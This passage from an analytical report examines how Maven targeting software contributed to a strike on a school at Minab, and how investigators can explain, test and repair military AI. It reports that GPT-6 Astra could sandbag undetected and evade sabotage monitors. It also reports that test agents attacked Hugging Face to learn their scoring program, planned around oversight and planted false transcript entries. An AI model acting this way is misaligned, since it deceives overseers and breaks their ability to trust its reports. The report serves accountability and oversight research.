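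Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, holds the Pentagon responsible. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed and that it had abandoned practices meant to prevent such errors. She also argues that AI can spread bad data faster and make people less willing to question a result, so the whole process needs careful design.

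Crootof also identifies a gap in the law. If nobody acts wilfully, nobody should face trial for a war crime, and victims of an accident may have no legal route to compensation. She proposes new ways to compensate civilians, which would give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents that are not crimes. The proposal matters for Minab because families have gone to an Iranian court, which held its first hearing in late November, and the United States has not accepted responsibility. Compensation would not replace a technical inquiry, though, because a government could pay the families without changing the database.

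Crootof overstates one point when she writes that Hegseth's Pentagon scrapped the civilian-harm policies. The Pentagon had not formally withdrawn the main instruction by September, but hardly anyone was left to carry it out, which supports her institutional argument.

### What "AI caused it" could mean

If the claim means that the model erred, no public account reports such an error, for example image-recognition software mistaking the playground for a parade ground or a language model inventing a military unit at the site. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and concern recognising objects in images, whereas at Minab the wrong classification was already in the data that went into Maven.

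A model error is still possible. If Maven had recent images of the school and was supposed to compare them with the target entry, its failure to warn anyone would be a software fault. Palantir added a function of this kind only after the strike, which suggests Maven did not have it in February. The logs would show which images were available and whether any check ran.

The evidence best supports a second reading, that the model passed on an error. The officials described an old classification going into Maven and a recommended target coming out, and Palantir's denial of responsibility for the data is consistent with that. But Maven may have done more than pass on the error, because it recommended the site for the first day and so turned one bad entry among many into a priority. Reviewers may also have thought that a recommendation based on 150 inputs was better supported than the single entry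 behind it.

The same strike could have happened without Maven. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, so staff working by hand would have had the same wrong entry. They might have prepared fewer targets, but the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, so the site could have been among them.

The claim could also mean that Maven's presence weakened human checking. The inquiry's officials say it did, and their account gives a plausible mechanism. If staff believed the software would flag stale intelligence, they would have read the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current, when it may have meant only that nobody had built the warning. In CAST terms, the reviewers would have had a wrong model of their tool.

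It is difficult to tell how much trust in the software mattered. Hurried reviewers can miss a school even if they don't trust the software, and the staff cuts had removed another check. The officials also work for the department under investigation, which may be more comfortable blaming excessive trust in a product than a commander's deadline. Investigators could test these explanations by comparing the Minab review with reviews of targets that staff prepared by hand under similar time pressure. If reviewers opened the source imagery much less often for Maven's recommendations than for the hand-prepared targets, that would support the officials' account.

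Maven very probably carried a human error into the strike plan, and over-reliance on it was probably a contributing factor. On present evidence, it is wrong to say that AI caused the strike if that means a model misidentified the school or chose to attack it. Attributing the strike to humans instead of AI is also misleading, because the staff's decisions depended partly on what they thought the software did.

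### Repairs after the strike

Palantir has added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool has already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that other records contain errors. It is unclear whether any of the anomalies concerned places that US forces had already attacked.

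Nobody has published an independent test of the tool. A count of the anomalies it found cannot show how many it missed. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten with badly outdated records. If the tool catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, reviewers will have about 58 warnings to examine, of which eight are real. The other two outdated records will get no warning, and reviewers may check those targets less carefully as a result. A fair test would have to measure missed errors, false alarms and the effect on reviewers. It should include sites such as Minab, where a civilian building stands beside a real military one.

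Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. This might well have caught the error at Minab, since Albergotti says a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But a conflict between the two sources should only start a review, because public maps can be wrong and an enemy could list a barracks as a school.

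These tools do not repair the database. When Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws and the delay in replacing it, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address either. No public account reports that the agency has connected the tool that held the 2019 note to the target database. Until the two are connected, an analyst who notices a new school elsewhere could write a similar note with as little effect.

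Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, with technical experts and some allies. Bloomberg reported no resulting change in how Centcom checks targets. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has expanded its use of Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum in March, the month the inquiry began, that made Maven an official programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September, according to Military Times. Many more units could therefore come to depend on Maven before they can read what investigators learned about its use at Minab.

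## Explaining a model's output after the event

Even with complete logs from Maven, the Pentagon's investigators would have to work out which inputs led the software to recommend a school as a target, why it responded to those inputs as it did, and why the staff accepted the recommendation. A post-hoc explanation is an account, which investigators or software produce after the event, of the inputs or internal features that drove a model's output. It can help with the first two questions but not much with the third, because a person's reasons for trusting a recommendation are not inside the model.

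| Question | Methods that can help | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drove the output? | Counterfactual replay, Shapley values, saliency maps, written reasoning | The inputs as the model received them |
| Why had the model learned to respond that way? | Tracing to training data, inspection of internal features | Training records and experiments |
| Why did a person accept it? | None directly | Interviews, time pressure, training, and a record of the screen |

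### Changing the inputs

In a counterfactual replay, investigators change one input and run the model again, if the log and the archived model allow it. Suppose software gives a building a "military site" score of 0.8, based on a database label and a satellite image. If the score falls to 0.1 without the label but rises to 0.9 without the image, the label mattered more.

Changing one input at a time can mislead investigators when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose the outdated label reached the model through two databases, and either copy was enough to produce a score of 0.9. An investigator who removed each copy in turn would see no change and might conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would reduce the score to 0.2.

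Shapley values avoid this mistake. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the score is the winnings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, give the formula, which in the notation of this example is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

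Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that excludes input i, |S| is the size of that group, and f is the model's score when it receives only the inputs in brackets. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the score from adding that input, taken over every possible order of adding all the inputs.

With a label L and image evidence I, there are four scores to calculate:

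| Inputs the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| L only | 0.9 |
| I only | 0.1 |
| L and I | 0.8 |

There are only two possible orders, so each value is the average of two differences:

φ_L = ½ [(0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.1)] = +0.7

φ_I = ½ [(0.1 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.9)] = −0.1

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between the final score and the score with no inputs. The label raised the score by 0.7 and the image lowered it by 0.1. In the earlier case of two identical labels, each copy would get 0.35, so both would still appear in the analysis.

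The model therefore relied on the label, but the calculation cannot establish whether the label was correct. The four scores would be the same whether the building was still a barracks or had become a school ten years ago. Investigators need the history of the database entry and better evidence about the building to find out which it was. The −0.1 is also a reason to open the image, because it shows that something there counted against the label, possibly a playground or only a shadow.

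The result also depends on what investigators substitute for a missing input. The model's training data may not have included blank labels, and replacing "barracks" with "school" could produce different values from leaving the field empty. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, and 150 inputs have about 1.4 × 10^45 possible combinations. That is too many to test in full, so analysts would have to test a sample or put the inputs into a few groups.

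### Models that recognised the grass

Li and colleagues, who work at a Chinese military university, used radar images of ten types of target that an American laboratory had collected in the 1990s. They grouped the pixels in each image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, then calculated Shapley values for these groups in eight recognition models.

The models identified between 93% and 98% of the test images correctly, but the ground around the target accounted for 27% to 50% of the attribution. The most accurate model depended most on the ground, which accounted for 50% of its attribution, compared with only 27% for the target itself. A commander who saw only the test scores would have picked that model.

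The study also partly explained why the models had learned this. The background differed slightly from one target type to another, and these differences were similar in the training and test images, so a model could rely on them without scoring worse on the test. When Li and colleagues randomised the contrast between target and background, the models relied less on the background, although the larger ones still used its texture. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the Shapley values alone, but it required access to the training data.

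The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. They describe correct recognition during training, not a particular mistake in the field, and they depend on how the analyst sets up the comparison. For MVGGNet, one of the eight models, the ground accounted for 34% of the attribution. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which used two regions instead of three and tested under different conditions, the figure for the same model was 56%. That paper calls the Shapley value a "rough estimate" of the background's effect.

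### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image most strongly associated with the model's output. It is quick to produce but easy to misread. A bright patch over a courtyard, for example, does not show whether the model responded to parked vehicles, the wall or a shadow. Investigators also usually want to know why the model output "barracks" instead of "school", but *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that existing tests of these maps focus almost exclusively on the score of a single class.

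An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. One way to test a saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model, is to delete pixels in order of their marked importance. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall faster than when pixels are deleted at random. Another test is to scramble the model's learned weights. If the map hardly changes, it only showed edges in the picture.

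*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes both checks on a model that reads hand signs. The deletion test covered 200 images. One type of map fitted tightly around the fingers and looked more convincing, but according to the paper, broader maps of the whole hand described the model more accurately. The maps passed the scrambling test because they collapsed into a nearly uniform field. They were still coarse, with each cell covering 16 by 16 pixels. On a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a cell that size would be eight metres across and might include both a school wall and the playground beside it.

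Developers can train a model so that its heatmaps highlight the object people expect. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against treating this as proof that the explanation is more faithful. An armed force should be suspicious of a supplier whose only evidence is sensible-looking heatmaps.

Even faithful maps take a lot of work to use, because somebody has to look through many images and decide what the bright patches have in common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to automate this. The method reduces the influence of the main object in each image, so that the surroundings count for more, and then groups similar images. A language model describes each group in five words. For example, a group with many errors might consist of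 vehicles in snow.

The method could pick out artificial disturbances, such as snow and blur, that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. It did less well on military vehicles, where it grouped images by their surroundings but gave several groups overlapping descriptions. The researchers also tested a recognition model on three public videos from Ukraine, and its uneven results show the need for such a method. The model was right 81% and 88% of the time on two of the videos but only 45% on the third. Alblas and colleagues do not think their method is ready to replace human inspection, but it could help an investigator check whether one wrong label is part of a wider pattern of errors.

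### Whether explanations help people

Researchers rarely check whether people understand their explanations, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found. One exception is *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 200 people.

Participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlight on each graph marked the part that supposedly determined the AI's choice. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that actually determined it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice in 20 more rounds without feedback.

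People predicted less accurately when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. An analyst's statement to an inquiry that the explanation "made sense" is therefore weak evidence that she understood the model.

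The graphs were deliberately meaningless, so a trained analyst looking at buildings might do better. The experiment also measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they could catch its mistakes. Baer and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier work on mistakes. In one study, incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts. Several other studies found that explanations made people rely more on the AI whether or not it was right, though some explanations reduced over-reliance. Adding an explanation to a targeting screen could therefore make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

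*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, logs each operator's decision before and after they use the interface. Researchers can then distinguish people who rightly took the AI's advice from people who abandoned a correct judgement. If a targeting system kept the same record, investigators could see whether an analyst first marked a building as "unclear" and approved it only after seeing the explanation, though they would still have to ask her why she changed her decision.

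### Looking inside the model and its training

To trace an output to training data, engineers estimate how much the output would have changed if they had left certain examples out. Suppose a model mistook a walled school for a barracks, and most of the images labelled "barracks" in its training set showed walled compounds with large courtyards. If leaving those images out sharply lowers the school's "barracks" score, they probably contributed to the error. The most convincing test is to retrain the model without them, but repeating this for every example takes too much computation, so engineers usually rely on approximations. A force that buys its model may not know what the training data contained.

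Tracing an output to its cause is harder still when the cause is a training method rather than a set of images. Even OpenAI could only suspect which combination of changes had made GPT-4o too flattering. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR wants investigators of AI misbehaviour to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it, and accepts that a full inquiry might take weeks or months. A military commander would have to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

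Engineers can also inspect internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable. They might train a small program, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal numbers whether an image contains a playground. If the probe succeeds, the information was present in the network, but the model may not have used it. To find out, engineers suppress or strengthen the pattern and check whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the network contained evidence of a school that did not affect its output, and better images would not have prevented the error.

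The names people give to such features can be wrong too. A feature named "playground" may actually respond to bright colours. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, addresses this problem in explanations that use human concepts. For now, investigators should treat a feature's name as a hypothesis to test.

### Written reasoning as evidence

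Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out something that changed the model's answer, though it is tempting to use as evidence because anyone can read it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of 12 models with public weights acknowledged hints that changed their answers. The study used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion about the right answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which was also among Young's 12 models. When the hint was a user's opinion, the models in Young's study acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

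Hints about the expected answer are common in a headquarters. Suppose a planner tells a model that the colonel is sure a building is a barracks. The model also identifies it as a barracks, and its reasoning cites tyre tracks and a fence but not the colonel. Investigators should run the model several times with the remark and several times without it. If the answers differ consistently, the remark influenced them, even though the reasoning never mentions it.

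They also need the full reasoning, because the final answer leaves out much more than the reasoning does. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates are uncertain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

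Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that unfaithful reasoning, which does not match the model's internal computation, may still be highly informative for spotting bad behaviour. An inquiry can use it in the same way. Investigators have a strong lead if the reasoning text describes a record as six years old and then treats it as current, but they learn very little if the text never mentions the record's age.

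Newer models may leave less evidence for reviewers to read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer was less able to detect misbehaviour from what it wrote and did. The Stack reported that the system card called this a "substantial decrease". Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

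These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide its behaviour. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of secret messages within ordinary text. Still, it concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Astra uses a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal processing before it produces text. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts worried more about the precedent, because they feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. An armed force that upgrades its planning software could therefore get better answers but have worse evidence of how the software reached them.

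### How METR read the agents' reasoning

In August 2026, reviewers used such text to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had carried out the attack the previous month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

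The reviewers matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, so they could follow how an idea spread from one agent to others. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents had joined the attack mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. The reasoning also showed that the agents had planned around a check of their transcripts that, as METR understood it, OpenAI had never set up. This mistake would have been hard to find from the agents' actions alone.

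The reviewers tested whether their data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the actions that had produced them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. A military inquiry could check the same way whether a unit has handed over all its logs.

Agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A military inquiry should use a different model for this work and have people check a random sample of its conclusions.

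The reviewers could not run the main model involved, so they could not replay its decisions. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The reviewers could therefore describe the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not explain why the models had learned to act on them.

### Requirements that follow from findings

If an inquiry finds that an old label drove a recommendation and that the staff did not know its age, the screen should show the label's age and source next to the score. The age must be counted from when someone last checked the label, not from when it was last copied. In the Shapley example, the analyst might see that the classification came from a manual entry that nobody had confirmed for six years. Showing age and source is the best requirement to start with because it doesn't depend on a faithful explanation. The dates come from the data, and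 an analyst can act on them without knowing anything about the model.

The system should also store any explanation the operator saw, along with the method and version that produced it. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, so an investigator who generates a new explanation may not see what the operator saw. If the explanation shown to an analyst highlighted a guard post but the new one highlights a playground, it would be unfair to blame the analyst for missing the playground. Storing the original explanation also lets investigators test whether it was misleading.

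A third requirement concerns which models a force buys. Assaad and Dorsey argue that black-box models "that cannot be interrogated for their reasoning processes" are ill-suited to military decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to provide faithful, readable reasoning and to declare any limits on how far people can interpret a system. Given Young's results, no supplier of a language model could honestly promise completely faithful reasoning. A declaration of limits is more realistic, and it should include measurements, such as how often the model's reasoning mentions a planner's stated opinion when that opinion changes its answer.

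For some tasks, a force could choose a model whose explanation is part of the calculation. The four scores in the Shapley example would fit a simple model that starts at 0.2, adds 0.7 for the label and subtracts 0.1 for the image, a sum anyone could check. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) studies models of this general kind for harder data such as images, but warns that a model can use its explanation directly and still give importance to meaningless features. A simple model may recognise fewer real targets. If it misses many more than a complex one, the force could keep the complex model for searching and use the simple one to combine the evidence about each site.

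### The case for testing instead

A sceptic could argue that armed forces should spend the money on testing rather than on explanations. A commander needs to know how often the software is wrong and under what conditions. Testing it on 1,000 sites with known answers, including schools still labelled as military sites, would measure that directly, whereas an explanation covers only one strike and nobody could be sure that it was faithful. People fly safely in aircraft whose physics they don't understand because engineers have tested the aircraft.

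This argument is right that a force that can do only one of the two should choose testing, since an error rate can justify withdrawing a model even when nobody knows the cause. But a test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. Alblas and colleagues point out that the possible inputs to a vision model are practically unlimited, and Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any dataset could capture a battlefield completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a correction, dated 9 September, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

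The radar study is the best reply to the sceptic, because its models had passed their test. The test images had the same flaw as the training images, so testing on more of them would only have confirmed the high score. The Shapley values suggested a better test, with the same vehicles on different ground. However, a good tester might have found the flaw without Shapley values. Earlier researchers had shown such models pieces of background with no vehicle, and the models still did better than random guessing.

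Explaining a model's output overlaps with testing it, since a Shapley value is calculated by running the model on altered inputs. Investigators can use an explanation to choose which alterations to try first. If it suggests that the model relied on the database label, they can give the model several hundred images of known schools, each with a false military label, and count how many it recommends as targets.

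## From findings to changes in the system

Once investigators know why a system failed, somebody has to repair it and show that the repair works. If an inquiry confirms that a recognition model labels farm lorries carrying water tanks as mobile missile launchers, the force can warn every unit the same day and stop using the model to find launchers. A lasting repair takes longer and can fail at several points.

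### The path to a repair

Engineers first reproduce the error, then use a counterfactual replay to find which part of the image caused it. If removing the tank is the only change that corrects the label, they know what to work on. If they can't reproduce the error, they can't tell whether a repair has removed it, so the restriction should stay.

They then turn the failure into a test case, which consists of an input and the answer the model should have given. One image is too few, so the engineers might collect 300 pictures of lorries with tanks, from different angles and seasons. They might add 300 of real launchers, because a model that never answers "launcher" would get all the lorries right. Someone else should keep half of the pictures from the engineers until the repair is finished, so that they can't adjust the model to fit the pictures used to test it.

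If the model is at fault, engineers can retrain it, make it refer doubtful launchers to a person, or remove launchers from its list of targets. Regression tests then check that what worked before still works. The overall score can rise even when the model gets much worse at recognising one class. For example, a test set of 10,000 images might include 500 lorries with tanks and 100 ambulances. Retraining raises the number of correctly labelled lorries from 300 to 480 but reduces the number of correctly labelled ambulances from 98 to 70. If nothing else changes, the new model labels 152 more images correctly but mislabels 30 ambulances instead of two. The test therefore needs a separate pass mark for each class, with the strictest marks for things that the law protects.

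Independent testers repeat the work with cases that the engineers have never seen. In 1983, Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that the people who run a weapons programme would not evaluate their own work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. Military lawyers also decide whether the earlier legal review still covers the changed system.

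Finally, the force gives the new version to one unit and compares its answers with the old version's on the same inputs. If errors don't rise, more units receive it. The old version should stay available in case the new one has to be withdrawn quickly. Monitoring continues after the last unit has switched, because earlier tests couldn't include later changes in the weather or in the enemy's disguises. Section 1501 of the House bill would require, in the most serious cases, a check that someone had carried out the plan, but it would not require most of these steps.

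### When retraining is the wrong remedy

Retraining changes how a model responds to its inputs, so it is the right repair for only some of the faults an inquiry may find.

| Finding | Suitable repair | Likely result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model mislabels lorries with tanks | Retrain the model or restrict its use | It may work |
| A building's record is years out of date | Correct the record and check others of the same age | The model still receives false information |
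| The screen hides the record's age | Change the display | The analyst still can't see the age |
| Analysts have too little time to check targets | Allow more time or approve fewer targets | There may be fewer errors, but people still miss the rest |
| A unit uses vehicle software to find people | Remove the permission and block the function | The misuse may become more effective |

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a check on target records. This is a repair of the second kind, though the check finds bad records without correcting them. In such cases an organisation may still be tempted to retrain the model, because the supplier does the work and no commander has to change a procedure.

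The US Navy had to decide what to repair after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew controlled the ship with touch screens. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The other sailor then slowed only one of the two propellers because their controls were not linked, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

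The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with a different steering system. The Board also found that the touch screens' design had made the errors more likely. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, which crews had asked for in surveys. Sailors can see and feel a lever's position, so this change helps even a tired or badly trained crew. It does much less to prevent an accidental transfer of steering. Preventing that requires a clearer display and better practice.

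The McCain collision was typical in having organisational causes as well as technical ones. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, wrote in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) that investigations of the Columbia space shuttle, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima disasters found social and organisational factors at least as important as technical ones. An inquiry that could recommend only software changes would have missed much of what went wrong in all three.

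### How retraining on incidents goes wrong

Even when the model is at fault, an inquiry usually produces only a handful of images, while the original training set may contain 100,000. If engineers add five new images, the model will hardly change. If they count each new image a thousand times during training, the five make up nearly 5% of the training material, and the model may memorise the particular lorry they show, its colour and the wall behind it. Engineers need many different examples of the same problem, which they may have to photograph or simulate.

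The new labels can also be wrong. If the military had added video of the Kabul strike to a training set while General Milley was still defending the strike, the aid worker's Toyota would have been labeled a correctly identified threat. Engineers should therefore wait to add footage until an inquiry has confirmed what the target was. They should also record where each label came from, so that they can remove it and retrain if the finding changes.

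A model retrained after a failure can fit that failure too closely. It may classify any vehicle with a water tank as harmless, or it may stop mislabelling water carriers but start mislabelling fuel tankers. Organisations also fit their rules too closely to the last failure. In Hawley's account of the Patriot shootdowns, the standby rule that commanders introduced after the first shootdown helped cause the second.

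Retraining can erase earlier skills as well. A network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training it only on new cases can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it could explain the loss of ambulances in the example above. The usual protection is to mix old examples with the new ones, but a force that bought its model may not have the original training data.

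The enemy may also respond to the repair. Once the model treats lorries with water tanks as harmless, an enemy who notices can fit water tanks to its launchers. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, explains that the defender is at a disadvantage because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender can block only those it knows about.

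One option is online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself in the field, as spam filters do. Kwik notes that this helps against opponents who adapt but makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. It also gives an enemy a chance to feed the model false data. For software that recommends targets, making frequent updates that must each pass the tests is safer than letting the model change between tests.

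### How many clean trials are enough

Testers often want to prove that a failure is rare. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

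| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound. A model that has passed 100 trials could be nearly perfect, but the trials can't rule out a rate of 30 failures in 1,000 uses. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700.

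The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from ten flights, and frames from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, testers may have little more than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If engineers build ten versions with that failure rate and run 3,000 new trials on each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testers should record every version that failed and use new cases to retest any version that passes.

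Old evidence becomes less useful when operating conditions change. A model might mislabel 0.01% of vehicles on bare ground but 5% of vehicles in snow. A test on 3,000 vehicles on bare ground would probably find no errors. In a winter campaign where half the vehicles are in snow, the model would mislabel about 2.5% of them, which is 25 times the 0.1% limit the testers thought they had proved.

Some changes to the system invalidate more of the earlier test evidence than others. If engineers only add a date to the analyst's screen, the tests of the recognition model still apply, though someone has to test the screen. If they retrain the network, any of its answers may change. Testers can quickly rerun the 3,000 stored cases to check whether the network now gets wrong any that it used to get right. But the engineers may have trained the new version on those cases, so testers need fresh ones to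 calculate a new upper bound.

This takes less work than it sounds. If a person needs five minutes to establish the right answer for each case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. Six new versions a year would take 1,500 hours, less than one full-time job. At an hour per case, they would take about ten people working full time. Proving the same rate separately for snow, dust, darkness and seven other conditions would multiply these figures by ten, so a force has to choose which conditions matter most.

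### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest publicly known version of Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. One of its stated aims is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. After a weapon has passed its first operational tests, developers must run regression tests on software changes to check that critical safety features still work, and they should automate these tests where they can.

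Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Under the rule on modified versions, which Kwik quotes, a weapon needs new reviews at both stages if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. This list is sensible because it makes a new enemy tactic a possible reason for review even if nobody has altered the software.

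The directive's weakness is that it requires a new senior review only if changes "substantially differ" from what officials approved. An approval for "military vehicles in all terrain" would cover a move from desert to snow that would need another review under a narrower approval. A programme office that wants to avoid another review therefore has a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start. The directive also does not cover decision-support systems, so updating software like Maven would not require a new senior review.

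According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research group CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December. CSIS wants the update to count the whole chain, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That definition would bring targeting software under the directive and would fit what happened at Minab better than one based on the missile.

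Legal review follows separate rules. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires its parties to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Countries differ on when to repeat the review. According to Kwik, Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons, and Britain repeats its review after any change in a system's use or capability. Belgium also reviews a weapon again when relevant new information appears, at least during development. It is disputed whether decision-support software needs such a review.

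### Iterative Assessment

Most of these rules require a new review when the system or its surroundings change. Kwik discusses cases where only what people know has changed, and illustrates the problem with two invented examples.

In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the model misreads a pattern on traditional clothing viewed from a certain angle. The testers had included local dress but had not tested it from that angle. Several platoons have the same problem, and each commander assumes it is an isolated accident.

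In the second, officers ask a language model to help analyse targets. They are under pressure and write urgently, and the model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. After a month, an outside group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. Nobody had altered either system, so a rule that requires a new review only after an alteration would not have applied.

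Kwik proposes a framework called Iterative Assessment. One part, Iterative Review, makes every legal approval provisional. Reviewers keep collecting data after the system enters service, without waiting for complaints, and can change the approval immediately. They might ban the drones from regions where people wear the clothing in question. Kwik thinks it reasonable to withdraw approval of the language model altogether. Telling officers to write calmly would not be enough, because a model that responds to urgency may respond to other moods.

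The other part happens in the field, because a legal office would probably need more than a month to act. Commanders monitor what their attacks do to civilians and share reports with neighbouring units and headquarters. They don't need a technical explanation before they act, so if several platoons report that the drones have attacked people in local dress, a commander can ground the drones while engineers look for the cause.

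Kwik presents the framework as best practice and does not claim that current law requires it. Much of it is already in NATO and American doctrine, which tells commanders to assess the results of each operation. But Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that in practice American forces put too few resources into collecting data after attacks and mostly asked whether they had achieved the military objective. After the cuts to its civilian-harm team, Centcom would have struggled to do this work.

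A harder objection is that the method relies on civilian deaths to reveal problems. Kwik accepts that some first failures may be unavoidable and concentrates on preventing repeats. Targets that analysts reject can reveal problems earlier, so reviewers should collect those near misses first.

The framework also depends on good faith. A command that doesn't want to find errors can call every approval provisional and collect very little data. Fixed deadlines would help. For example, an approval could expire after six months unless the unit submits its figures on errors and rejected targets.

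### Sections 1512 and 1513

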